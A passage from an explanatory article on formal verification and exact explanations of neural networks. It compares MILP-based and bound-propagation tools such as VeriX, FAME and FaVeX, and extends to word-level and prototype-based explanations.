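This equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. A final unit adds up the conditions, and the query is whether the sum can reach the number of conditions. A solver that could always answer quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The hard part, which the original proof got wrong, is excluding fractions, because three inputs of 1/3 would also satisfy the condition.

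Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for very simple networks, including those with one hidden layer and one output and those whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the opposite question, whether the output stays below a threshold for every input in a region, is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard), even with one hidden layer and one output. The proof works for any region with some volume, so a small perturbation radius does not avoid the worst case.

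Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is a question of this "for every input" kind. Finding a minimal set takes at most one such check per feature. Finding a minimum set means deciding whether there is a set of at most k features such that every input that matches them gets the same prediction. Even a correct set is hard to check, because the check is itself a verification problem. Questions of the form "is there a set such that for every input" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is larger than NP.

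These worst-case results show that no known algorithm is fast on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard. Marques-Silva calls it a common misconception that NP-hard problems are intractable in practice, and notes that modern solvers for logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables. Networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles are built only to test verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 such networks, with puzzles of 2 to 100 variables whose answers the organisers know in advance.

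We also can't conclude that trained networks are easy to verify. The same report mentions 60,000 queries about image classifiers, and a leading verifier left about 5% of them unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. Complexity theory can't settle whether a typical query is easy, so that has to be measured.

### Queries per explanation

Listing all linear formulas takes one query per region, plus a final query. Each query has one more constraint than the last.

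The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature, which is 784 for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for an input to the image classifier VGG-16. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the queries could take up to 13 hours for one digit and more than three months for one VGG-16 image. Later queries also tend to be harder, because every feature that the program frees stays free, so they cover a larger part of the input space.

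De Palma and colleagues reduce the number of queries by testing many features at once. Their program first tests whether all features can vary together. This usually fails, so it tries each half of the features, then each quarter, and so on. If the verifier proves that a group of 100 pixels can vary, one query has replaced 100. As soon as a single feature fails, the program switches to testing features one at a time, because De Palma and colleagues found that large groups of unnecessary features rarely turn up after that point. The program also starts new queries from the case distinctions it made in earlier ones.

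Grouping features does not reduce the work for those that stay in the explanation, because the program has to find a separate counterexample for each one to prove that the explanation is minimal. An explanation with 300 pixels needs 300 counterexamples.

### Loose relaxations and unstable ReLUs

A MILP solver first solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which each z can take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation allows every output the network can produce and some it can't, so its lowest output is never above the network's true lowest output. If that value is high enough to prove the property, the query is finished. If not, the solver picks a ReLU and considers "on" and "off" as separate cases, each with a new relaxation. This method, called branch and bound, avoids trying all activation states one by one.

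The network f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) from the previous section needs only one split to settle whether f can fall below zero when x₂ is 0.6 and x₁ is free. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.4, and the relaxation gives −0.16, which is still inconclusive. The solver then splits on the second ReLU. If it is off, f is at least 0, and if it is on, f is at least 0.2. So f cannot fall below zero, and the solver doesn't need to split on the first ReLU.

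With k undecided ReLUs there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. The number the solver has to examine depends on how tight the relaxations are, which depends on the limits M⁺ and M⁻ from the encoding, known as big-M constants. Suppose the total entering a ReLU always lies between −1 and 1, and the encoding uses those limits. When the total is 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 0.5. If the encoding uses limits of −10 and 10 instead, the relaxation allows outputs up to 5. Looser limits therefore let the solver rule out far fewer cases.

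Even with perfect limits, the big-M relaxation can be arbitrarily bad for a ReLU with several inputs, according to Huchette and colleagues, although it is as tight as possible for a ReLU with one. The encoding records how large the total can get, but not which combinations of inputs produce it. A stronger encoding gives the tightest possible relaxation of each ReLU by adding separate copies of all its inputs, which requires at least a million extra variables between two layers of 1,000 ReLUs. Tight relaxations of single ReLUs also don't produce a tight relaxation of the whole network, and in experiments the stronger encoding has often performed worse than its theory suggests.

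A ReLU is stable if it is always on or always off in the region, and unstable if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

A wider input region makes more ReLUs unstable. If both inputs of f can move by at most 0.1 from (0.9, 0.6), both ReLUs stay on, and f reduces to 2x₂ − 1. If they can move by 0.2, the second ReLU can switch off, for example at (0.7, 0.8). A wider region also loosens the relaxation of each already-unstable ReLU, since the gap grows with the range of its total. This is one reason a guarantee over the full range of every feature takes so much more computation than one for a small perturbation radius.

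Depth makes this worse because errors in the bounds carry over from layer to layer. Suppose the network in the example, again with x₂ at 0.6 and x₁ free, feeds its output f into another ReLU, max(0, f). The true values of f run from 0 to 0.2, so this ReLU is stable. But interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.6, so the program has to treat it as unstable. The ReLU's output range is then too wide as well, and so are the ranges of all the ReLUs that depend on it. Fischetti and Jo tightened the bounds by solving two small problems per ReLU. For 230,000 ReLUs, that would mean solving 460,000 problems before the first query, and the problems for later layers would include all the layers before them.

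This is why Dethise and Canini found model size to be "not a good indicator" of explanation time. That time depends on how many ReLUs are unstable in the chosen region and how tightly the program can bound them. How a network was trained can affect both.

ReluSplitter, a tool whose output the 2026 competition used as a benchmark, gives a direct demonstration. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that some of its stable ReLUs become unstable. The new network computes exactly the same function, but verifiers find it harder to prove the same property. A comparison of image classifiers in the competition report points the same way. Widening a network raised the share of unanswered queries from 6.6% to 14.3% at one perturbation radius, but left it at about 1.3% at a radius four times as large. (The networks for the two radii had different training, so the radius alone does not explain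 the difference.)

### Where MILP is still in use

MILP solvers do well when few ReLUs are unstable, and current verifiers mostly use them for such cases. Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools of 2026 combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. Bound propagation calculates upper and lower bounds for each layer from those of the layer before. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, ignores the dependence between units. Better versions preserve some of that dependence by bounding each ReLU with linear formulas. These bounds can be looser than those from a MILP solver, but a graphics processor can compute them for many cases at once.

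The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, works mainly in this way. For smaller networks it also has a MILP mode, in which bound propagation computes tight limits for the ReLUs and a commercial solver then solves the MILP. Vibecheck, which came second, uses MILP solving as one of several techniques. Bright, which came seventh, can pass individual cases from its branch-and-bound search to a MILP solver. This makes sense because every split fixes one ReLU and may make others stable, so a case deep in the search can be small enough for MILP even if the original network was too large.

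Verifiers of this kind have made much larger sufficient-feature explanations possible, and De Palma and colleagues built their program on one. They are less useful for listing every linear formula, because a program that does this has to visit each linear region. A verifier that checks a property can stop at the first counterexample, and it can prove the property for thousands of linear regions at once if a single bound covers them all.

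## What happens when exact explanation is tried on images?

Exact methods can explain small image classifiers, so Dethise and Canini's "not applicable" is too strong there. Several programs can find a set of pixels that provably determines a prediction, and for networks with a few dozen ReLUs they can also prove that no pixel can be dropped from the set. For networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, the programs still find sufficient sets, but these are large, and it is unclear how many of their pixels are needed. Dethise and Canini's statement still holds for the image classifiers in practical use, which are even larger. It also holds for their own kind of explanation, because none of these programs lists a network's linear formulas.

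### Small changes to each pixel

The explanations of small networks in the earlier sections mostly let each free feature take any value in its range. For an image, such an explanation would have to fix most of the pixels, because someone could draw a different digit in a large patch that was left free. Programs for images therefore let each free pixel change by at most a small perturbation radius ε. The condition for a sufficient set is otherwise the same.

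On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 0.05 lets a grey pixel with value 0.5 range from 0.45 to 0.55. For colour photographs, papers often give the radius in steps of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

Narrow ranges keep more ReLUs stable, so each query gets easier. The condition, known as local robustness, is also what most neural network verifiers specialise in. An explanation program can therefore use the fastest available verifier instead of the general-purpose MILP solver.

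The guarantee is weaker because a pixel left out of the explanation is shown to be irrelevant only for small changes. The proof does not cover a black label stuck over that pixel, for example. The size of the explanation depends on both the image and the chosen radius. If the radius is so small that no change within it can alter the prediction, the explanation is the empty set. *FAME* leaves such images out of its averages. De Palma and colleagues explain predictions at a radius of 16/255 for a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255.

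### One pixel at a time, or half the image

VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced in 2023, is essentially the deletion algorithm with a verifier in place of the solver. With a complete verifier and unlimited time, the explanation is minimal. In practice each query has a time limit, and a pixel stays in the explanation if the verifier can't settle its query in time. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary pixels.

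The order in which the program tests the pixels strongly affects the size of the explanation. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on a network with 20 ReLUs that recognises German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset). With the same images and radius, the average explanation had 737 features using VeriX's order and 352 using a better one. *FAME* points out that choosing a good order requires some idea of which pixels matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

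VeriX+, from 2024, uses a better order and tests many pixels at once. Suppose an image has eight pixels and only the sixth has to stay fixed. The program first lets pixels 1 to 4 vary together, and the verifier proves that the prediction holds, so all four are free. Letting pixels 5 to 8 vary too fails, and so does adding only 5 and 6. Pixel 5 alone passes and pixel 6 alone fails, so the program fixes pixel 6. Finally, 7 and 8 pass together. This takes six queries instead of eight, and the reduction is much larger for an image with long runs of irrelevant background. The result is the same as testing pixels one by one in the same order, so VeriX+ also gives a minimal explanation if the verifier answers every query.

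Searching by halves saves time only when most pixels are irrelevant. On a network with 20 ReLUs for handwritten digits, De Palma and colleagues found that it cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds. On a network with 230,000 ReLUs, where more than half of the pixels stayed in the explanation, it raised the time from about 7,980 to 9,165 seconds. Most of the group tests failed, and the program had to split those groups again.

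### Why two irrelevant pixels can matter together

Testing every pixel separately in parallel, then freeing all those that pass, would be much faster but would give wrong explanations. In Marques-Silva's two-input example, either input alone can drop from 1 to 0 without changing the prediction, but dropping both changes it.

Small changes to pixels can add up in the same way. Suppose the predicted class leads by 0.5, and a slight change to either of two pixels can reduce the lead by up to 0.3. Changing one pixel can't change the prediction, but changing both can, because together they can reduce the lead by 0.6. In an image with hundreds of pixels, every pixel could pass its own test even though the prediction is not robust. VeriX+ avoids this mistake because when it tests a group of pixels, it lets them all vary together, along with the pixels it has already freed.

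Fixing pixels in bulk is safe, however, because a counterexample that exists with some pixels free still exists when more are freed. A program can therefore test many pixels in parallel, each against the same set of free pixels, and fix every one that allows a counterexample when freed.

### Freeing pixels in bulk

FAME, a program by researchers at Airbus, the French institute IRT Saint-Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses bound propagation to free many pixels in one step. For each wrong class i, bound propagation gives a linear formula that is never below the true difference between that class's score and the score of the predicted class c:

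fᵢ(x) − f_c(x) ≤ Wᵢ·x + wᵢ.

Class i cannot overtake class c as long as the right-hand side stays at or below zero. At the original image, the right-hand side is usually negative. Changing pixel j by at most ε raises it by at most ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight in Wᵢ. Because the formula is linear, the increases from different pixels add up. The program can free any group of pixels whose combined maximum increase would not push the right-hand side above zero for any wrong class. It doesn't have to examine how the pixels interact inside the network, because the bound already allows for the worst case.

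*FAME* gives an example with two wrong classes, whose budgets are 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

Pixel 3 has the smallest maximum share, so the program removes it from the explanation first. It can then remove pixel 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Removing pixel 2 would raise the total for class 1 to 12, which is too high, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation. This does not prove that pixel 2 is needed, since the true difference between the scores may be well below the bound.

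Finding the largest group that fits the budgets is a knapsack problem, which a MILP solver can solve exactly. The simple rule in the example does almost as well. In a single round, its explanations were on average fewer than nine pixels longer than the solver's, and the rule ran 9 to 12 times faster.

A useful budget is hard to get because the bounds have to hold for every image that the program considers. If all the pixels can vary, the bounds may be too loose to leave any budget. FAME therefore starts with bounds for images in which at most m pixels differ from the original, whichever pixels those are. It frees a group of up to m pixels, recomputes the bounds with that group free and a limited number of others allowed to change, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to free. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, repeating these steps shortened the average explanation from 190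 pixels to 122.

FAME's result is always sufficient, but it is minimal only in the sense that the bounds are too loose to prove that another pixel can be freed. To get an explanation that is minimal in the usual sense, FAME passes its result to VeriX+.

On GTSRB-CNN, a small convolutional network for traffic signs, VeriX+ alone took 185 seconds per image and kept 338 pixels on average. FAME took 7.4 seconds and kept 322. Even without a proof of minimality, FAME's sets can be smaller than the minimal sets from VeriX+, because the two programs free pixels in different orders and end up with different sets. When VeriX+ was then run on FAME's results, the average stayed at 322 and the total time rose to 138 seconds. FAME's sets were thus already minimal, and proving this took most of the time. On the MNIST network, the same step removed about nine of the 122 pixels.

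FAME does not always produce smaller explanations than VeriX+, although the paper states that it consistently does. For a fully connected network on the same traffic signs, VeriX+ kept 313 pixels and FAME kept 333. The networks are also very small. The description of GTSRB-CNN lists only 20 ReLUs, and the network distinguishes ten kinds of sign with 90% accuracy.

An appendix describes a harder test on ResNet-2B, a residual network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. (Residual networks have shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output.) ResNet-2B sorts CIFAR-10 images, which are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes such as "cat" and "airplane". VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. On average, a single round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476. The repeated rounds took about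 32 minutes per image and left an explanation of 548 pixels, more than half of the picture.

But the same appendix reports that the full procedure, which ends by testing the remaining pixels individually, freed only 241 pixels on average. The last step can only free more pixels, so the number should not have fallen. *FAME* doesn't explain the difference, which could come from averaging over different sets of images. Until this is resolved, it is safer to say that FAME's explanations for ResNet-2B contain somewhere between half and three quarters of the image.

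### Pixels that the verifier cannot settle

FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, scales further. Besides testing groups of pixels and reusing case distinctions, it finds counterexamples faster. After each failed search, it keeps the image that came closest to a wrong prediction. When it frees the next pixel, it starts the new search from that image and changes only that pixel.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, searching by halves alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing earlier proofs reduced this to 275 seconds, adding the new counterexample search reduced it to 55, and switching to single pixels after the first failure reduced it to 30. Average explanation length differed by only a few hundredths of a feature between these versions, which suggests that the verifier resolved almost every query and that nearly all the explanations were minimal.

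Larger networks benefit much less from reusing proofs. CNN-7, a convolutional network with seven layers and 230,000 ReLUs, gained almost nothing. De Palma and colleagues suspect that with so many ReLUs, a case distinction that helped with one query rarely helps with the next. For CIFAR-10 images, standard explanations of CNN-7 averaged 731 features and took about seven hours each, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. These features are certainly sufficient, but because the program found no counterexample, there is no proof that any of them is needed.

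The remedy was to change the definition. FaVeX can sort the features into three groups:

- **invariant**: the verifier proved that the prediction holds when they vary
- **counterfactual**: the verifier found a changed prediction
- **unknown**: the verifier reached no answer in time

VeriX fixes an unknown pixel at its original value. FaVeX leaves it free in later queries, so there are more ways to change the prediction and counterexamples are easier to find. On CNN-7, this version took 6,533 seconds per image, a little under two hours, and kept 733 features. It found counterexamples for 467 of them, and the other 266 remained unknown. The prediction is certain to hold if all 733 stay fixed.

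Some of the 467 counterfactual features may be unnecessary, though. De Palma and colleagues give a small example, a network with nine inputs for diagnosing breast cancer. The verifier can't decide whether the seventh input is irrelevant. If the program then fixes that input, the verifier proves that the eighth is irrelevant. If the program leaves the seventh free, the verifier finds a counterexample for the eighth, which is then labelled "counterfactual". The label therefore means that the prediction can change when this feature varies together with the invariant and unknown ones, not that the explanation would fail without it. The new definition coincides with that of a minimal explanation only when there are no unknown features.

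De Palma and colleagues argue that the counterfactual features are still the most informative part. In their example of a handwritten digit, these pixels form a recognisable change of shape, while the standard explanation covers a large part of the image. Their argument is plausible, but this is only one image, and which features count as counterfactual rather than unknown depends on the order of testing. For CNN-7, three different orders gave explanations of 729 to 736 features, of which 467 to 522 were counterfactual.

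The results for CNN-7 are averages over only three images, so another three could give noticeably different figures. CNN-7 is also unusually favourable for its size because it was trained to be easy to verify. An ordinary network with as many ReLUs would probably be harder to explain. Training for verifiability can also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that, in the 2026 verification competition, a CNN-7 trained this way for CIFAR-10 reached 83.5% accuracy when trained for a radius of 2/255, but only 57.2% when trained for 8/255.

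### The results side by side

The table combines results from *FAME* and De Palma and colleagues. "Relaxed" means the version of FaVeX that leaves unknown features free.

| Program | Network and dataset | Radius | Images | Features kept | Time per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | MNIST-CNN | 0.05 | up to 100 | 160 | 57 s | minimal |
| FAME | MNIST-CNN | 0.05 | up to 100 | 122 | 5.6 s | sufficient |
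| VeriX+ | GTSRB-CNN | 0.01 | up to 100 | 338 | 185 s | minimal |
| FAME | GTSRB-CNN | 0.01 | up to 100 | 322 | 7.4 s | sufficient |
| FaVeX, standard | 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 0.1 | 100 | 287 | 30 s | mostly minimal |
| FaVeX, relaxed | CNN-3 (24,600 ReLUs), CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 462, of which 210 counterfactual | 1,151 s | sufficient |
| FaVeX, standard | CNN-7 (230,000 ReLUs), CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 3 | 731, no counterexamples | 25,487 s | sufficient |
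| FaVeX, relaxed | CNN-7 (230,000 ReLUs), CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 3 | 733, of which 467 counterfactual | 6,533 s | sufficient |
| FAME | ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 100 | 548 (783 for the full procedure) | 1,935 s (repeated rounds) | sufficient |

Times are comparable only between the two rows for the same network. The MNIST-CNN and GTSRB-CNN results come from an Apple M2 Pro processor, the FaVeX results from Nvidia RTX graphics processors, and the ResNet-2B results from an Nvidia A100, a much more powerful chip. The radii also differ. The table doesn't show that FAME is faster than FaVeX, because nobody has run both on the same network and machine.

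Even with these reservations, the explanations are long. The 122 pixels for MNIST-CNN are about a sixth of the image, but on the MNIST version of CNN-7 the relaxed explanations averaged 457 of 784 pixels. These counts don't measure whether a person learns anything from such a set.

### A guarantee against one particular mistake

All of these programs treat every wrong class alike. For traffic signs, this can waste computing time, because mistaking a stop sign for "no passing" is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h limit. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a program that checks a prediction against a single wrong class the user chooses.

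ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, whose pixels can all vary within the radius without the chosen wrong class's score reaching the other class's. In an example with 16 pixels, the check fails for all 16 and for the top 8, but succeeds for the top 4. Further tests between 4 and 8 give a final list of 5. The search takes only about 12 queries even for an image with 3,072 input values, because the program doesn't check each pixel separately.

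ViTaX gives a guarantee of the form "even if these pixels change slightly, the network will not score 60 km/h above stop". It lists pixels that can change as long as all the others stay fixed, whereas VeriX's sufficient-feature explanation lists the pixels that must stay fixed. ViTaX's guarantee also compares only two classes, so a third could still score higher than both. If the same check succeeded against every wrong class, the pixels outside the list would be a sufficient-feature explanation, though not necessarily a minimal one. The list also depends on the ranking, which is only an estimate, so a different ranking might give a longer list.

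This may be more useful than a minimal explanation to a safety engineer who already knows which mistake to worry about, but it reveals less about why the network recognised a stop sign.

### Verifying larger image classifiers

Verifiers can already prove properties of much larger image classifiers than any in the table above. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included two ResNets for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), one of them almost identical to the widely used ResNet-18, and another for TinyImageNet (200 classes). It also included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The best tool on each benchmark achieved the following:

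| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| CNN-7 and wider versions | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The best tool was Vibecheck on TinyImageNet and alpha-beta-CROWN on the other three. The percentages are a poor guide to typical queries because the organisers of each benchmark selected which queries to include. For the three ResNets, they removed images for which simple bound propagation was enough. For CNN-7, they chose many queries that had taken a long time in earlier tests.

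The full score on VGG-16, by far the largest network in the benchmarks, shows that the software can process a network of this size and prove some properties of it. It doesn't show that VGG-16 is easier to verify than a small ResNet, because difficulty also depends on the query. The VGG-16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. When only one pixel can change slightly, most ReLUs should stay stable even in a huge network, so a proof can be fairly easy.

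Explaining a prediction also takes far more than proving one such property. If a verifier proves that the prediction holds when every pixel changes by up to the radius, the minimal explanation is the empty set, which is correct but reveals nothing about what the network responds to. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the user learns that the prediction can change, but not which pixels have to stay fixed to prevent it. Finding those pixels takes many more queries. If one in ten of the 50,176 pixels in a VGG-16 image had to stay fixed, proving that the explanation is minimal would take about 5,000 counterexamples.

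These queries would also be harder than most in the competition. An explanation program keeps freeing pixels until the prediction is only just safe. After that, it tests sets of pixels that are barely small enough or barely too large. Loose bounds can't prove such cases, and counterexamples are rare, which is probably why seven hours of computation on CNN-7 found no counterexamples. Even a verifier that answered 99% of queries would leave about ten pixels undecided in a CIFAR-10 image and about 500 in an image for VGG-16.

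A verifier can also be wrong. In the competition's regular track, alpha-beta-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. But an explanation is easier to check than to find. Another verifier can confirm with a single query that the final set is sufficient, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

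## Would an exact explanation in pixels or tokens be useful?

Most people could do little with an exact explanation in pixels, even if a solver had unlimited time to find one. A pixel has no fixed meaning, and neither does a single coordinate of a word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network). Whole words are better units, and some exact statements about them are useful. Researchers have also built explanations from image segments, prototypes and concepts instead of pixels. These are easier to read, but with prototypes and concepts the guarantee no longer covers the part of the network that computes them from the pixels.

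### Inputs with and without a fixed meaning

If an input has a fixed meaning, people can check an explanation against what they already know. Age, for example, means the same thing for every patient. An engineer expects higher throughput to lead to a higher video bitrate, and would suspect a fault if an exact formula gave throughput a negative weight. People have no such expectations about a single pixel, because it may be part of a digit in one picture and background in the next. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right changes the value of many pixels but not the digit it shows.

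A single token carries more meaning than a single pixel, but an exact formula for a language network has a separate weight for each coordinate of each token's embedding, not one for the token itself. An embedding often has hundreds of coordinates, and raising one coordinate of the embedding of "film" by 0.1 usually gives a vector that is not the embedding of any word.

The formulas are also long, and each applies only to a small range of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the formula for one class score has 3,072 weights. In a network with 230,000 ReLUs, a tiny change to the picture can switch one of them, and then a different formula applies. A reader would learn exactly how the score responds to changes too small to see, but not how the network distinguishes cats from dogs. Even for small networks, Dethise and Canini note that the separate formulas don't show when several neighbouring regions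 together behave almost linearly.

One way to explain a network with many inputs is to vary only two and map its output. This works for Pensieve, which chooses video bitrates, because buffer and throughput matter by themselves and 25 inputs give only 300 pairs. An MNIST picture has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and most of the maps would probably show a single class, since two pixels rarely decide what a digit is. Holding the other inputs at their averages, as in the Pensieve study, would also turn the rest of the picture into a grey blur.

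A slice doesn't have to follow individual pixels, because the method works on any region with linear borders. One axis could be the brightness of the whole picture and the other a gradual blend into a second picture. For a small enough network, the result would be an exact map that people could read. But most meaningful changes, such as rotating a digit or moving a car to the left, are not linear in the pixels.

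### What the other pixels may do

A sufficient-feature explanation avoids weights, but it depends on how the remaining features are allowed to change. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, an early version of the VeriX paper, explain the classification of a handwritten "2". Within their chosen radius, the explanation contains much of the white stroke and some of the black background. They suggest that the classifier might classify the image as a 7 if the bottom of the stroke could change, and as a 0 or a 3 if certain dark pixels on the left and in the middle could turn white. The altered digits are only illustrations, but the explanation does include the background pixels, which a person would probably have overlooked.

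The same picture can have very different explanations under other rules:

| What the other pixels may do | Explanation of the "2" |
|---|---|
| take any value | probably most of the picture |
| change within a very small radius | no pixels, because nothing can alter the prediction |
| change within a moderate radius | parts of the stroke and some background |
| change only into other realistic digits | probably fewer pixels than if any value is allowed |

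These explanations answer different questions, so none is more correct than the others. The last is closest to what people usually want to know. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that ruling out impossible inputs can shorten explanations and reveal some that would otherwise be missed. Suppose a car-hire firm accepts customers who are adults and have a driving licence. If only adults can hold a licence, having one is sufficient for acceptance. Without that constraint, the explanation would also have to include age, because the solver would treat licensed children as possible customers.

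For images, the constraint is hard to state. A rule such as "a licence implies adulthood" is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for "looks like a photograph". A second network that generates realistic pictures could replace the formula, but the proof would then cover only the pictures that this network can produce.

### What the other words may do

A radius in pixel space at least has a natural unit, the step of 1/255, but embeddings have no such unit. If we multiply every embedding by ten and divide the weights of the next layer by ten, the network gives the same outputs, but a radius of 0.1 is now a tenth as large relative to the distances between embeddings. A small ball around a word's embedding may also contain no other word's embedding, in which case the guarantee covers no other input that anyone could type.

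In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) treat all the coordinates of a word as one feature, so that each word is either fixed or free. One example is the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". Its smallest explanation grows from no words at a radius of 0, where nothing can change, to all ten words at a radius of 0.1, and there is no basis in the text for choosing one radius over another. La Malfa and colleagues expect that most explanations would be the entire text if each free word could take any value.

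They therefore also let each free word change into one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding. Ten words with ten options each give ten billion sentences. To cover them all at once, the program computes the smallest box that contains the neighbours' embeddings and runs a verifier on the whole box. If embeddings had two coordinates and the words were at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would be a square, including corners where there may be no word. The guarantee is valid for every substitute, but the explanation may include words that it would not need if the verifier checked only real words.

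The neighbours also depend on the embedding. In embeddings based on how often words occur together, opposites such as "good" and "bad" are often close because they appear in similar sentences. La Malfa and colleagues train their embedding on the sentiment task itself, which moves words with a similar effect on the prediction closer together. This makes the substitutions more sensible but less likely to change the prediction. Each word also changes independently, so "lord of the rings" could become something like "king of the bracelets".

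Words still have a clear advantage over pixels, because people can ask questions about them. La Malfa and colleagues use their method to test for bias, for example whether a director's name can change the network's verdict on a film. With every other word fixed, the verifier either finds a change to the name that reverses the verdict or proves that no allowed change does. That result is easy to understand, even if the full explanation of the review would be long. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on texts of up to 100 words, so their results are evidence that words are useful units, but not that the method works on a modern language model.

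### Segments instead of pixels

The simplest way to get larger units in an image is to group neighbouring pixels. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Bassan and Katz that groups pixels into segments, which makes explanations larger but easier to read. The proof is still exact, because the verifier fixes or frees all the pixels in a segment together. Grouping also reduces the number of queries, perhaps from 784 to 20 for an MNIST digit.

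However, the explanation can only be as sensible as the segments. *VeriX* (2024), a later version of the VeriX paper, gives an example from Anchors, a popular program that uses segments to explain predictions, but without a proof. In an image of a "keep right" sign in front of a strong light, the segmentation was wrong, and part of the explanation lay outside the sign.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) replaces the proof with a statistical guarantee. It starts from scores that estimate each pixel's influence, and keeps the segments in which enough pixels score above a threshold. The threshold is the highest at which the classifier still makes the same prediction from those segments alone. The method sets this threshold using a sample of images, so that the segments will be sufficient for a chosen share of new images from the same source. This can work for large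 classifiers, but it does not guarantee that the explanation of any particular image is sufficient.

### Prototypes

Some networks have more readable units built in. ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, divides its internal representation of a picture into patches and compares each patch with a set of prototypes, which are patches from training images. It then scores each class with a weighted sum of the similarities. It explains its classification by showing the user the most similar prototypes, usually ten.

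Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that this can mislead. In their example, a network with five prototypes classifies a penguin:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
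| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the closest prototype is the royal beak. If another picture had similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, the royal beak would still be the closest prototype, but emperor would have the higher score, 137 to 115. An explanation that names only the closest prototype would therefore be the same for both pictures, even though the predictions are opposite.

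Adding the second-closest prototype, the emperor neck patch, solves the problem. Since the list is in order of similarity, every prototype left out can have a similarity of at most 3. Even in the worst case for the royal penguin, with 3 for the emperor beak and the belly and 0 for the crest, royal scores 95 and emperor scores 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits the similarity of every prototype left out.

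This calculation needs no solver. A second version of the method works with individual patches and uses the known distances between prototypes. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second prototype, the patch is at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second.

Soria and colleagues tested seven datasets. Ten prototypes were enough on average only for MNIST. For the others, the average ranged from 25 for cars to 897 for CIFAR-100. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones, for example 141 instead of 12 for cars. They conclude that prototype networks need many components for a guaranteed explanation, and that this weakens the claim that such networks are interpretable. The claim that many components are needed is too strong, because their program lets the similarities of the omitted prototypes vary independently, and perhaps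 no real picture produces the worst combination. A tighter calculation might need fewer prototypes.

The design of the network also makes a large difference. In their 2026 paper, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other prototype networks. These are the results for photographs of 200 bird species, with the standard deviation after each average:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
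|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

PIP-Net does well because most of its prototypes have zero weight for most classes, so their similarities don't matter. The large deviations suggest that many explanations are much shorter than average and a few are very long. TesNet, the most accurate network, needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, so short explanations do not seem to require losing accuracy. The patch-based version did worse on the birds and exceeded the time limit for both TesNet and the Gaussian network.

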